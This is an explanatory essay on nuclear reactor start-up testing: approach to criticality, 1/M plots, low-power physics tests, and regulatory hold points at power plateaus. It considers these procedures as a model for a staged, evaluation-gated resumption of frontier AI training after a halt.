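# Nuclear reactor start-up testing and hold points as a model for resuming frontier AI training

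## How a reactor is started, and what an AI developer would be resuming

Commissioning is the testing that brings a built or rebuilt nuclear reactor to full-power operation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) places it between construction and handover for commercial operation. Engineers get every system working, check it against the design, load the fuel, start the nuclear reaction at almost no power, and then raise the power in stages, reviewing the results before each increase. They work in stages because some faults appear only when the reactor is running, and some of those only at high power.

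Anyone who halted the training of the most capable AI models and later wanted to allow it again would face a similar difficulty. Some dangers of a larger model may not appear in a smaller one, so developers who returned straight to full scale could encounter them there for the first time. Reactor operators have decades of practice at avoiding this, and their methods could be a model for ending a halt. Judging those methods requires a little reactor physics, which explains what the steps are for.

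### The chain reaction and its controls

A power reactor gets its heat from fission. A neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, which splits into two lighter nuclei and releases energy and, usually, two or three new neutrons. Some of these neutrons escape the core or are absorbed without causing fission, and others split more nuclei. Engineers track this balance with the multiplication factor, k, which is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. When k equals 1, the reactor is critical and the chain reaction sustains itself at a steady rate. Below 1, the reactor is subcritical and the reaction dies away. Above 1, it is supercritical and power rises.

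"Critical" describes a reactor's normal working state, though in ordinary speech the word suggests an emergency. A reactor can be critical at any power level, even a tiny fraction of full power, so operators can start the reaction and study it for some time while it makes hardly any heat.

Reactivity measures how far a reactor is from criticality and is defined as (k − 1)/k. Operators change it by moving control rods, which absorb neutrons, and in a pressurized water reactor (the most common type) also by changing the amount of boric acid in the cooling water. Even small values matter because their effect compounds with each generation of neutrons. In an example from *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, a US Department of Energy training text, 1,000 neutrons become 1,105 after 50 generations when k is 1.002.

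Whether that is alarming depends on how long a generation lasts. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, emerge at the instant of fission and cause the next fission within about a ten-thousandth of a second, so 50 generations of them would pass in five thousandths of a second, too fast for any operator to control. But about 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium-235 are delayed. They come from the radioactive decay of fission products, on average about 12.6 seconds after the fission. The IAEA's *Introduction to Water Cooled Reactor Theory with the Micro-Physics Simulator Lite Edition* (2019) calculates that, with these delayed neutrons, the power of a reactor with k at 1.0001 doubles about every 444 seconds. With prompt neutrons alone, the same formula gives a doubling time of less than a second. The reactor stays manageable as long as its reactivity remains below the delayed fraction,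 and engineers can calculate that limit in advance.

Operators also get warning before they reach criticality. A subcritical core always contains some stray neutrons from sources other than the chain reaction, and the core multiplies them. If S source neutrons enter each generation, the population settles at S/(1 − k). With 100 source neutrons, it settles at 500 when k is 0.8 and at 1,000 when k is 0.9, so the population doubles each time the distance to criticality halves.

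Rising temperature can also slow the reaction. As fuel heats up, its uranium-238 nuclei vibrate faster and capture neutrons over a wider range of energies, which leaves fewer for fission. This effect is immediate, while the cooling water's effect takes a few seconds. Water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons are better at splitting uranium-235, so fission decreases when the water warms and becomes less dense. In a reactor with both effects, a rise in power heats the core, the heat lowers reactivity, and the rise slows or stops. DOE calls such a reactor self-regulating. But the water's effect depends on the reactor's design and on how much boric acid the water contains. When the water expands, it carries boron out of the core, and above a certain boron concentration, warming adds reactivity instead of lowering it. Fresh fuel needs the most boron to hold it back, so it makes sense to measure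 the effect in a new core instead of assuming it.

When a measurement passes a safety setting, the reactor scrams. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Scram* defines this as a sudden shutdown, triggered automatically or by an operator, usually by rapidly inserting the control rods. In one IAEA simulator exercise, the rods take four seconds to insert fully. Fission power drops sharply within seconds, then fades over some minutes as the last delayed neutrons arrive.

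A reactor keeps producing heat after fission stops, because the fission products go on decaying. Just after shutdown, this decay heat is 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's earlier power. The training text *Decay Heat* puts it at 70 megawatts for a reactor that had been producing 1,000, falling to about 2 percent of the earlier power within an hour and 1 percent within a day. Pumps or natural circulation must carry that heat away, or the fuel may overheat and even melt.

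### What a reactor accumulates as it runs

The amount of radioactive material in a core at shutdown depends on how hard the reactor ran and for how long, which is the physical reason for doing the first tests at low power. Based on the proportion given in *Decay Heat*, a reactor held at 5 percent of 1,000 megawatts would produce at most about 3.5 megawatts of decay heat at shutdown, and less if it had run only briefly. A cooling failure would then develop more slowly, giving staff more time to respond.

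A reactor in early testing also has less radioactive material to release. Four barriers normally stand between the fission products and the outside world: the ceramic fuel, the metal tubes around it, the closed cooling circuit, and the containment building. If all four failed in the first week of low-power testing, the core would release little compared with one that had run for a year.

Repair is easier for the same reason. Neutrons make the metal around the core radioactive, and fission products make the fuel dangerous to approach, so repairs require more shielding, remote handling and waiting with every week at high power. Regulatory Guide 1.68, the NRC's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), states that during power ascension, the staged rise from low to full power, staff can correct a design or construction fault more easily if the reactor has so far produced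 little power and few fission products.

Some fission products also disturb the reaction. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons more strongly than almost anything else in the core. It comes mostly from the decay of iodine-135, which has a half-life of 6.6 hours, so the amount of xenon lags behind changes in power. After a change, it drifts for a day or two before it settles, and operators adjust the rods or the boron to compensate. A reading from the first hour at a new power level can therefore differ from one taken two days later even when nothing is wrong.

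### The sequence from first test to full power

All water-cooled reactors start up in much the same order, but the number of steps and who approves each one vary by country and design.

| Stage | What the staff do | Reactor power |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before fuel | Test each system, and the systems together, as far as they can without a nuclear reaction | None |
| Fuel loading | Place the fuel assemblies in the core and keep it subcritical | None |
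| First criticality | Add reactivity slowly until the chain reaction sustains itself | Close to zero |
| Low-power tests | Measure how the core behaves and compare it with the predictions | Normally below 5 percent |
| Plateaus | Raise power to a set level, hold it there, test and review, then rise again | About 25, 50 and 75 percent in a US pressurized water reactor |
| Full power | Finish the remaining tests and hand the plant over for commercial operation | 100 percent |

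The plant first supplies electricity to the grid partway through the increase in power. In the American scheme, each plateau ends at a hold point, where people designated by the plant's licensee must approve the test results before power rises again.

Under the NRC guide, staff should do as much testing as they can before any fuel goes in, when testing is safer. But they cannot test the main steam isolation valves at high flow, or the plant's response when the turbine suddenly loses its whole electrical load, until the reactor is making large amounts of steam. They also cannot test how the fuel and control rods perform until these are in use. The guide's rule for ordering these tests is that the safety of the plant should never depend entirely on untested equipment.

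The guide sets six purposes for the initial test program, the American term for the tests before and after fuel loading. The program should give further assurance that the design is adequate and that the builders installed the equipment as the design required. It should validate the analytical models, as far as practical, and verify that the assumptions used to predict accidents and disturbances are correct or at least err on the safe side. It should also familiarize the operating and technical staff with their plant and try out the operating and emergency procedures.

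The purposes that concern models and assumptions are easy to overlook, and they may matter most for the comparison with AI. No one will stage a major accident to check the accident analysis, but staff can check the same calculations against milder events, such as a deliberate turbine trip at half power. If the plant survives the trip but behaves in a way nobody predicted, the accident analysis is in doubt even though the equipment worked.

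The NRC guide reports that earlier applicants typically allowed at least nine months for the tests before fuel loading and at least three months for start-up testing, and it says that anyone planning to go much faster should justify it. Some of that time is spent waiting for temperatures and pressures to settle, and running equipment long enough for early defects to appear. The guide also says power ascension should be "orderly and expeditious", and treats a prolonged ascent as a possible sign of weak maintenance, weak operation or a basic design fault.

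Two recent American reactors show how long start-up can take in practice. Southern Company's *Milestone is pivotal prior to startup testing and commercial operation* (2023) announced in August that technicians were about to load 157 fuel assemblies into Unit 4 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and projected commercial service by the end of that year or in the first quarter of 2024. The reactor first went critical on 14 February 2024, after which operators still had to raise power "through multiple steps", according to Georgia Power's *Vogtle Unit 4 reaches initial criticality*. By 1 March, when the American Public Power Association reported the unit's first connection to the grid, the projection had moved to the second quarter. Unit 3 at the same plant went critical on 6 March 2023, connected to the grid on 1 April and entered commercial operation on 31 July. It took nearly five months to get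 from criticality to commercial operation, whereas all the testing from fuel loading onward typically takes at least three months.

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *REGDOC-2.3.1, Conduct of Licensed Activities* applies the principles of commissioning, in proportion to the risk, to the refurbishment, modification and life extension of existing reactors as well as to new plants. A halted AI developer would be more like the operator of an existing reactor than a first-time builder, since it would be going back to something it had done before.

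### What a halt on frontier training would stop

A modern AI model is a neural network, a calculation whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, a developer feeds it an enormous amount of text and other data. At each step, computers compare the model's prediction with what came next and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. In a later phase, the model attempts tasks such as writing software or solving mathematical problems, and training reinforces whatever led to success. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Training one can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

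Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in that run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For the first phase, a common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model that uses a trillion parameters on every token, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Compute is convenient to limit because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and an outsider can estimate it roughly from the number of chips and the length of the run. It is an imperfect measure of a model's capabilities, because training methods improve and the same number of operations later yields a more capable model.

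Developers use capability evaluations to find out what a model can do. These sets of tasks might show whether the model can break into computer systems, help someone make a biological weapon, or carry out AI research without human help. Developers can run them on the finished model or on checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved partway through training. Other tests measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives its users or keeps to the limits of its task. A model may do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

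A halt on frontier training would forbid new training runs above a limit on compute, measured capability, or both. Its terms would have to specify whether developers could continue training their existing models. Unless the halt went further, people could keep using existing models, and researchers could keep training small ones.

The chips, data, code and saved checkpoints would also survive the halt, and if chip factories had kept working there would be more chips than before. Without further rules, a developer's first run after the halt could be larger than any run before it. Similarly, a newly fuelled reactor has nearly everything it needs for full power from the start, and it stays at 25 percent because the operators follow a procedure.

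A stepped resumption would apply a similar procedure to AI training. Developers would begin at a limited scale, and a model would have to pass a set of tests, called an evaluation gate, before a larger training run could begin. Could a halt end this way, with the results at each level justifying the next, as they do in a reactor start-up?

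## From fuel loading to low power: predicting each step before taking it

When starting a reactor, operators must first avoid an accidental start. A core goes critical once it holds enough fuel and little enough absorber, and during fuel loading the reactor vessel is open and people are working above it. Operators therefore predict the point of criticality while the core is still well short of it, then approach it in steps. Before each step, they write down what the neutron detectors should read afterwards, and they stop if the actual reading is different.

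This works only if the detectors are picking up enough neutrons to measure. Fresh uranium fuel emits very few neutrons of its own, so staff usually put a small neutron source in the core. Without one, the detectors might show nothing until the chain reaction was already growing fast.

### How a subcritical core multiplies neutrons

With S source neutrons per generation, a subcritical core settles at S/(1 − k) neutrons, a result that comes from adding up the generations. The newest S neutrons are all still present. The S that arrived one generation earlier have become kS, the S before them have become k²S, and so on. The total is

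N = S(1 + k + k² + k³ + …) = S/(1 − k)

Engineers call the factor 1/(1 − k) the subcritical multiplication, M. In an example from DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, k is 0.6 and the source supplies 100 neutrons per generation. The neutron population rises from 100 to 160, 196 and 218 over the next three generations and levels off at 250 after about ten, so M is 2.5.

The count rate takes longer to level off as k approaches 1, because the descendants of earlier neutrons die out more slowly. DOE puts the usual wait at one or two minutes, and longer close to criticality. An operator who reads the counter too early gets a count that is too low and concludes that criticality is further away than it is.

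M is awkward to plot because it grows without limit, and no particular value of it marks the critical point. Its inverse is much more convenient. Since 1/M equals 1 − k, it falls to exactly zero at criticality. Operators rarely know the strength of the source, or what fraction of the neutrons reaches a detector, but both cancel out when they divide one count rate by another:

C₀/C = (1 − k)/(1 − k₀)

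Here C₀ and k₀ are the count rate and multiplication factor at the start, and C and k are the current ones. Operators plot C₀/C against whatever they are changing, such as the amount of fuel, the rod position or the boron concentration, and extend the line to zero. The ratio differs from the true 1/M by a constant factor, which doesn't change where the line reaches zero, so the plot is still usually called a "1/M plot".

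### An approach to criticality in numbers

In an invented example, the staff of a new pressurized water reactor are bringing it to criticality by diluting the boric acid in its water, measuring the boron in parts per million (ppm). The detectors read 10 counts per second at 2,000 ppm, 20 at 1,600 ppm and 40 at 1,400 ppm, which makes 1/M equal to 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The three points lie on a straight line that reaches zero at 1,200 ppm.

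The reactor is now 200 ppm from its forecast critical point. The procedure lets the staff dilute only half that distance, to 1,300 ppm, where the line gives a 1/M of 0.125 and a count rate of 80. If the line is right, halving the distance always doubles the count rate, so a departure is easy to spot.

| Boron (ppm) | Counts per second | 1/M | Forecast critical boron (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | 1 | None yet |
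| 1,600 | 20 | 0.5 | 1,200 |
| 1,400 | 40 | 0.25 | 1,200 |
| 1,300, as predicted | 80 | 0.125 | 1,200 |
| 1,300, as measured | 100 | 0.1 | About 1,233 |

Suppose the detectors settle at 100 instead of 80. A line through the last two measured points now reaches zero at about 1,233 ppm. The reactor is still subcritical, but it is only 67 ppm from criticality, not the 100 ppm the staff expected. If they had trusted the earlier line and diluted straight to 1,210 ppm, intending to stop just short of criticality, they would have passed through it on the way.

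Chance is an unlikely explanation. Random scatter in a neutron count is roughly the square root of the number counted. In 100 seconds the staff expected 8,000 counts, give or take about 90, and they got 10,000. The boron sample may have been wrong, the water poorly mixed, or the detector faulty, or the core may be more reactive than its designers calculated. The operator stops to find out which, because until then the staff can't reliably predict the next step.

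### When the line bends

Real plots are seldom straight, and the direction of the bend determines whether the forecast errs on the safe side. *Startup Physics Testing of Advanced Reactors* (Bays, Jaradat and colleagues, 2024) surveys the start-up of six unconventional reactors, all of which used 1/M plots. Later slides under the same title (Bays, 2024) explain how the curves can mislead. If a curve is steep at first and then flattens, the extrapolated line reaches zero too early, so criticality arrives later than forecast, which is a safe error. If the curve is shallow at first and then steepens, as in the invented example, criticality arrives sooner than forecast. Adding too much fuel at once or using a detector with a poor view of the source can cause this.

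DOE's training example, in which an operator withdraws a control rod, shows how large the error can be. The first two inches raise the count rate only from 50 to 55, because the end of the rod is moving through a part of the core with few neutrons. On a plot of inverse count rate, a line through those two points reaches zero at 22 inches. The true critical position is about 13 inches, and the line reaches zero there only after the operator has withdrawn the rod to 4 inches. An operator at 2 inches who went half the remaining distance to the first forecast would have stopped at 12 inches, only about an inch short of criticality. The half-distance rule is therefore not enough by itself, and it helps to check the line against a separate prediction.

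At Fort St. Vrain, a helium-cooled reactor in Colorado, the plot curved in the safe direction while staff loaded the fuel. A second plot, made as they withdrew control rods from the full core, curved in the unsafe direction and exposed a fault in the measurements. Bays and colleagues trace the problem to detectors outside the core, which mostly picked up neutrons from its outer columns. When the inner and outer rods were at different depths, the outer columns no longer represented the whole core, so the detectors gave misleading readings of its power. The operators responded by restricting how the rods could move.

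At Japan's High Temperature Engineering Test Reactor, which first went critical in November 1998, the measurements were sound but the calculation was wrong. According to Bays, designers had predicted criticality with 16 columns of fuel, give or take one, and it took 19. Two different kinds of computer code had agreed on 16, but both relied on the same poor information about impurities in the graphite, where nitrogen and boron were absorbing neutrons. After correcting this, along with their nuclear data and their treatment of the fuel particles, the designers arrived at 18, give or take one. They had also been able to draw on extensive experiments with a low-power mock-up of the core.

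This error was on the safe side, since the core was less reactive than predicted, but the codes' agreement would have given no warning of an error in the other direction either. The 1/M plot didn't depend on either code, because it extrapolated from the behaviour of the actual core. Operators thus have one forecast calculated in advance and another that they update as they go, and they have a reason to stop if the two disagree. The second forecast works because 1/M has to reach zero at criticality. It is far from clear that any measurement of an AI model could serve as a similar guide to its capabilities.

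Most of these six reactors were first attempts at unusual designs, so their record probably makes prediction look harder than it is for a standard water-cooled reactor, whose designers can compare it with many earlier cores.

### Chicago, 1942

The method dates from the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1. A group led by the physicist Enrico Fermi built it in late 1942 by stacking graphite blocks and uranium under the stands of a football field at the University of Chicago. As the pile grew, they measured its neutrons, plotted a quantity that would fall to zero at criticality, and forecast that the pile would go critical with the 57th layer.

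On 2 December, Fermi's group withdrew the last control rod in stages. Before each stage, Fermi worked out on a slide rule where the count would level off, and the group then waited to see whether it did. Late in the morning a safety rod dropped into the pile because someone had set its trip point too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. In the afternoon, after the final withdrawal, the count kept climbing, as Fermi had predicted. The pile ran for 28 minutes at about half a watt. It had no cooling system or radiation shield, so the group relied on the safety rods and Fermi's forecasts.

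### Rules for fuel loading and first criticality

American guidance makes this caution part of the written procedure. For fuel loading, the NRC recommends that licensees predict the core's reactivity in advance and decide what staff will do if the measurements deviate from the predictions. A licensee may use detector readings from an essentially identical earlier core instead of a calculation. Someone other than the person who installed the fuel and control components should verify that they are in the right places.

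The procedure should also specify when to stop loading. The NRC's examples are unexpected multiplication, a failed detector, a failed emergency boron system, and a loss of communication between the control room and the people handling the fuel. The procedure should list the actions or approvals needed before loading can resume, so that the crew doesn't have to decide this on the spot. A senior licensed operator with no other duties supervises the work, and at least one detector should be audible in the control room. In general, the loading order should make each new assembly add less reactivity than the ones before it.

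Canada's regulator, the CNSC, divides its version into requirements and guidance. Where its document is part of a plant's licence, staff must check during loading that the core is still subcritical, and use the results to decide how much fuel they can safely add next. They must have predictions to compare with the measurements and define the largest deviation they will accept. Under the guidance, staff should stop loading when measurements deviate from predictions, and resume only after finding and correcting the root cause. A licensee can depart from the guidance, but is expected to explain how its own approach meets the requirements.

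Before first criticality, staff time the control rods as they drop into the core. The NRC recommends further drops for any rod whose time is more than two standard deviations from the group average. In a reactor that will go critical by boron dilution, staff withdraw the control rods before diluting, so the rods can drop back in if the reaction grows too quickly.

The licensee must again predict the critical boron concentration and rod positions, and set out what staff will do if the plant departs from those predictions. The detectors must register at least half a count per second, with a signal more than twice the background noise. A signal at that minimum rate is still very weak, since collecting 100 counts takes more than three minutes and measures the rate only to within about 10 percent.

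There is also a limit on how fast the reactor may pass through criticality. Engineers describe the speed by the reactor period, the time in which power grows by a factor of about 2.718. The NRC wants the period to be at least about 30 seconds, which means power grows no more than about sevenfold in a minute.

The limit makes more sense in terms of reactivity, ρ. When power is rising steadily with period T, the two are related by

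ρ = l/T + Σ βᵢ/(1 + λᵢT)

where l is the average time between neutron generations. The sum covers six groups of delayed neutrons, with βᵢ the fraction of neutrons in each group and λᵢ the rate at which the nuclei that emit them decay. With DOE's figures for uranium-235, a period of 30 seconds corresponds to a reactivity of about 0.0015. That is less than a quarter of the delayed fraction, 0.0065, at which the reactor would become prompt critical, meaning that prompt neutrons alone could sustain the reaction. According to DOE, the power of a prompt critical reactor could rise by several thousand percent in less than a second. The 30-second limit keeps the reactor well away from this, and allows people time to react.

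As a backstop, staff set the automatic scram for high neutron levels to its lowest value, about 5 to 20 percent of full power.

### The low-power tests

Once the reactor is critical, staff can test how it responds to its controls and to changes in temperature. These tests normally stay below 5 percent of full power, which is also the limit in some American plants' first operating licences. The main physics measurements need far less power. At Fort St. Vrain, staff measured how neutrons were distributed along the height of the core while the reactor was producing less than one watt.

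The boron concentration at criticality is the simplest check. If it is far from the prediction, the fuel may have the wrong enrichment (its proportion of uranium-235) or the wrong amount of built-in absorber, or the calculation may be biased. American practice has been to review a prediction that is off by more than 50 ppm and to accept an error of up to 100 ppm. But in a typical pressurized water reactor, a 100 ppm change in boron changes reactivity by 0.007 or more, which is greater than the delayed neutron fraction. A prediction within the accepted error can therefore still be unsafe to act on directly, so operators don't simply dilute to the calculated concentration.

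Staff measure the temperature coefficient, the change in reactivity per degree, by slightly warming or cooling the whole core at such low power that fission adds no noticeable heat. At Fort St. Vrain, they kept the reactor under 100 watts and heated the helium coolant in steps of 28°C, letting the core settle after each. A positive coefficient would mean that warming increases reactivity, so a rise in power could cause a further rise. In a pressurized water reactor, the NRC wants this coefficient verified over the range of temperatures and boron concentrations at which the reactor may first go critical, because a high boron concentration can make it positive. Staff also verify the boron coefficient, the change in reactivity per ppm of boron. An error in it would affect every later calculation for using boron to control power or keep the reactor shut down.

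Control rod worth is the reactivity that a rod or bank of rods removes when inserted. Operators can measure it by withdrawing a rod slightly from its critical position, timing the rise in power, and converting the period into reactivity with the equation above. They can also dilute the boron slowly while inserting a rod bank in small steps to compensate. The results show whether the rods can shut the reactor down with enough margin, even if the most effective rod sticks outside the core.

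Neighbouring rods interfere with each other, so measuring them one at a time is not enough. Two rods in the Experimental Breeder Reactor II, an American sodium-cooled reactor, were worth 6 percent less when withdrawn side by side, according to Bays.

The total reactivity can look right even when the fuel is in the wrong place. If a crew swapped two assemblies, the critical boron concentration might barely change, yet one part of the core could run much hotter than intended. Staff therefore map the neutron flux, or intensity of neutrons, across the core and compare the map with the calculated pattern. This can reveal misplaced fuel, the wrong enrichment, or a control rod that has come loose from its drive. The NRC allows staff to make the map at higher power if the instruments inside the core need a stronger signal.

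| Measurement | Fault it could reveal | Typical band in a US pressurized water reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Critical boron concentration | Wrong enrichment or absorber content, or a biased calculation | Review beyond 50 ppm from prediction; accept up to 100 ppm |
| Temperature coefficient | Warming that adds reactivity, or removes less than assumed | Within about 0.00003 per °F of prediction, and negative in the operating range |
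| Control rod worth | Weak rods and too little shutdown margin | Within about 15 percent for one bank and 10 percent for all banks together |
| Flux distribution | Misplaced fuel or a detached rod | Matching positions agree within about 10 percent |

These bands mix two kinds of limit. A review criterion tests the prediction, and engineers recheck their calculations if a result falls outside it. An acceptance criterion tests whether an assumption in the safety analysis holds, so missing it is more serious. A temperature coefficient could miss its review criterion and still be safely negative. The international standard for testing refuelled reactors (ISO 2022) uses review criteria and leaves acceptance criteria out of its scope.

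Bays and colleagues report that predictions for Fort St. Vrain matched measurements to within 4 percent for the temperature coefficient and 3 percent for the shutdown margin, though individual rod groups differed by up to 12 percent. Predictions were less accurate for Superphénix, a French sodium-cooled reactor, whose control rods had significantly less effect on reactivity than designed. Engineers in effect adjusted their calculations until they matched the measurements. This was reasonable, but the match is no longer evidence that the model is right. Testing the model would require a new measurement under conditions that played no part in the adjustment.

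Low-power testing also covers equipment that needs hot water or steam, including relief valves, steam-driven pumps and the systems that remove decay heat. Staff check that the range of the sensitive detectors used during the approach to criticality overlaps with that of the detectors used at higher power, so that they can monitor the reaction without a gap. In some plants, they also turn off the coolant pumps to see whether natural circulation carries heat away as the designers calculated. Under the NRC's guidance, the licensee must evaluate and approve all the low-power results before power ascension begins.

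## Raising power in plateaus: what is tested at 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent

Low-power tests reveal a lot about the core but little about the rest of the plant, because the reactor makes almost no heat. Operators test the rest by raising the power in plateaus. They hold a US pressurized water reactor at about 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of full power, running tests and reviewing the results at each level.

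Some faults appear only at high power. Steam and feedwater flow faster as power rises, and at certain speeds the flow can make pipes vibrate or resonate. Radiation around the reactor also increases with power, so a gap in the shielding may be harmless at 5 percent and hazardous at 100. Other faults are present from the start but are too small to notice at low power. For example, an error proportional to power is five times as large at 50 percent as at 10.

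The NRC's 2013 guide gives approximate power levels for many of its power ascension tests. Where it gives none, staff should run the test at the lowest practical power.

| Approximate power | Representative tests | What they could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 percent | Loss of the generator and all outside power | Backup power or cooling that fails to take over |
| 25 percent | Operation of relief, bypass and turbine valves | Valves that open late or at the wrong pressure |
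| 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent | Core power map, power coefficient, heat balance, changes in electrical load | A core or control system that departs from predictions |
| 50 percent | One high-worth control rod fully inserted | Unexpected hot spots elsewhere in the core |
| 50 and 100 percent | Detection of a misaligned rod, radiation surveys | Detectors that miss the rod, gaps in shielding |
| 50 and 90 percent | Loss of feedwater heating | A larger rise in power than predicted |
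| 75 to 85 percent | Control of xenon | Swings in power that operators cannot damp |
| 100 percent | Coolant pump trip, turbine trip, full load rejection | Systems that respond too slowly or in the wrong order |

The feedwater test goes no higher than 90 percent, probably because it raises reactor power and starting below full power leaves room for the rise. When the feedwater heaters fail, colder feedwater cools the reactor coolant, which adds reactivity in a core with a negative temperature coefficient.

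### Measuring the power and the core

To hold a reactor at 50 percent, staff need to measure its power accurately. Neutron detectors outside the core respond quickly, but they pick up only the neutrons that leak out, and the fraction that leaks changes when rods move or the water warms. A heat balance is slower but more reliable. Staff measure the flow and temperature of the water entering the steam generators and the condition of the steam leaving them, calculate how much heat the steam carries away, and adjust the detector readings to match.

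The heat balance test can take several attempts. Arkansas Power & Light's *Arkansas Nuclear One Steam Electric Station Unit Two Startup Report* (1979) describes the tests on a new pressurized water reactor that reached its 50 percent plateau on 24 June 1979. Staff ran the heat balance test six times there. A reactor trip cut short the first run, and the next three were also unsatisfactory. After the fourth, staff found inconsistencies in the constants for the feedwater flow meters. They corrected these and got a satisfactory result on 12 July. They also adjusted each protection channel until it agreed with the plant's heat balance calculation to within 0.2 percent of full power.

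The Arkansas staff mapped the core with detectors inside it, comparing the power of each of its 177 fuel assemblies with the prediction. The fuel at the hottest point will be the first to reach its limits as power rises. That point was producing 1.84 times the core average, about 6 percent above the designers' prediction of 1.74 and within the permitted 10 percent.

The power coefficient is the change in reactivity for each percent change in power. The staff measured it by moving the central control rod and adjusting the turbine to keep the average coolant temperature constant. Power then settled at a new level, where the feedback from the change in power cancelled the reactivity the rod had added or removed. The result was within about 0.1 percent of the prediction.

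The temperature coefficient was harder to determine. Two methods of measuring it gave results that differed by about a quarter, although they had agreed at 20 percent power. The company attributed part of the difference to predictions calculated for almost fresh fuel. The real fuel had by then produced about 19 times as much energy as the calculation assumed. Both results passed, but a pass can mean very little when the acceptance criterion is this wide. The permitted error was larger than the predicted coefficient, so even a measurement of zero would have passed.

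### Causing trips on purpose

By this point, staff have tested most of the protective equipment separately, but they still need to know whether it works together, in the right order and fast enough. They test this by deliberately causing a disturbance, with the crew briefed and the recorders running, instead of waiting for a real fault. If an unplanned scram occurs, they also use it to check how quickly the control rods dropped.

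In a full load rejection, staff open the breakers that connect the generator to the grid. Without the electrical load to resist it, the turbine speeds up, and its control valves must quickly cut off most of the steam. The reactor is still producing full heat, but the turbine is using much less steam, so steam pressure and coolant temperature rise. Bypass valves should send steam straight to the condenser, relief valves should open if the pressure keeps rising, and the control rods should reduce power or shut down the reactor. Staff then compare the turbine's peak speed, the pressures and the timing with their predictions.

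The NRC wants plant staff to open the breakers in whatever way produces the greatest credible turbine overspeed. The plant's own electrical supplies should be connected as they normally are at full power, so that the test also shows whether the pumps and controls stay powered.

In a turbine trip, valves shut off the steam to protect the turbine, and the reactor suddenly loses its main route for removing heat. At 20 percent power there would be little steam to divert, so the test would hardly strain the equipment. A test at full power is much closer to the event the plant may one day have to withstand.

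Staff test the loss of all outside power at only 10 to 20 percent power. The generator trips, the grid supply disappears, and the coolant pumps stop. The control rods drop, backup supplies must power the essential equipment, and natural circulation must carry the decay heat out of the core. The test is mainly meant to show whether the backups take over. Low power is enough for that, and it leaves less decay heat to remove if they fail.

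Xenon's effect on stability is tested at higher power because neutrons destroy xenon faster there, which can make the balance of power between the top and bottom of the core unstable. If power shifts towards the top, the extra neutrons there destroy xenon, which lets power at the top rise further. Some hours later, the extra iodine produced by that rise decays into xenon and pushes power back towards the bottom. Power can swing between the two ends over a day or so even while the total stays constant. Staff must show that they can control these swings, or rely on tests at an essentially identical plant.

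The Arkansas staff also used such a swing to calibrate the detectors outside the core against those inside it. They started one at 50 percent power and recorded it for 60 hours. The swing took the core through many different distributions of power, so the calibration covered a much wider range than steady operation would have provided.

### Rules for ordering the tests

The rule that safety should never depend entirely on untested equipment explains much of this sequence. A full load rejection relies on the bypass and relief valves, so staff check those at 25 percent. Before going above 25 percent, they check that the auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies the steam generators when the main pumps are unavailable, can start without damaging water surges in its pipes. The first full-power trip is still harder on the equipment than any earlier test, but by then staff have seen each important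 part work.

The NRC also rules out any test, operating mode or arrangement of equipment that engineers have not analysed, or that falls outside the assumptions of the plant's accident analysis. Staff who thought of a new test during the ascent would therefore need an analysis before running it. They should test the plant with one coolant pump out of service if it is meant to run that way, but they can't turn off a pump just to see what happens. Plateau tests are therefore good at checking predictions but much less good at discovering dangers that nobody has imagined.

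The NRC also wants test predictions to be based on real or expected values and on the actual state of the plant. An accident analysis, by contrast, is deliberately pessimistic. It might assume that the control rods drop slowly, the pumps deliver less water than they really do, and the core has an unfavourable temperature coefficient.

Suppose the pessimistic accident analysis predicts that a turbine trip will raise steam pressure by 100 pounds per square inch, a realistic calculation predicts 50, and staff measure 80. The plant seems to have a comfortable margin against the pessimistic figure, but the rise was 60 percent larger than the realistic calculation predicted. The engineers have therefore misunderstood something, and their accident analysis may contain the same mistake.

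### Checking that the next step is safe

The NRC's *Power Level Plateau Data Review* (1980), also known as Inspection Procedure 72600, told government inspectors how to check a licensee's decision to go above 25 percent. They had to confirm five things:

1. The licensee had completed all the tests. If it had dropped a required one, it needed documented permission from the NRC.
2. The licensee had evaluated and resolved every anomaly.
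3. It had reviewed the operating limits that apply at the next power level and put them fully into effect.
4. It had surveyed the core and plant to make sure that both the rise and the arrival at the new level would be safe. The surveys should cover the distribution of neutrons, the performance of the core, the heat balance and any leaks from the reactor's pressurized circuit.
5. It had extrapolated the results so far, compared them with the predicted performance, and found it "reasonable and prudent" to continue at least to the next plateau.

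The extrapolation is the most important of these, because a plant that was safe at 25 percent but would be unsafe at 50 could satisfy all the others. Under the procedure, inspectors were to emphasize core limits such as the heat produced per foot of fuel rod.

Suppose this limit is 13 kilowatts per foot, and the hottest point is producing 3.5 at 25 percent power. If the power distribution stays the same, that point will produce 7 at 50 percent, 10.5 at 75 percent and 14 at full power. The reactor can safely go to 50 percent, but staff already know they can't take it to 100 without changing something. In practice, heat and xenon alter the distribution, so staff measure it again at each plateau and extend the forecast from there.

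Extrapolating from radiation surveys taken between 20 and 50 percent power, the Arkansas staff expected dose rates in parts of the reactor building to exceed 100 millirem per hour at full power. They proposed warning signs in some places because people would rarely need to go there. Where radiation might be streaming through openings for pipes and cables, they proposed measuring again at higher power before deciding whether to add shielding.

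The fifth item would be hard to copy in a stepped resumption of AI training. A developer would have to forecast a larger model's capabilities from the current model's results, and would need some reason to trust the forecast.

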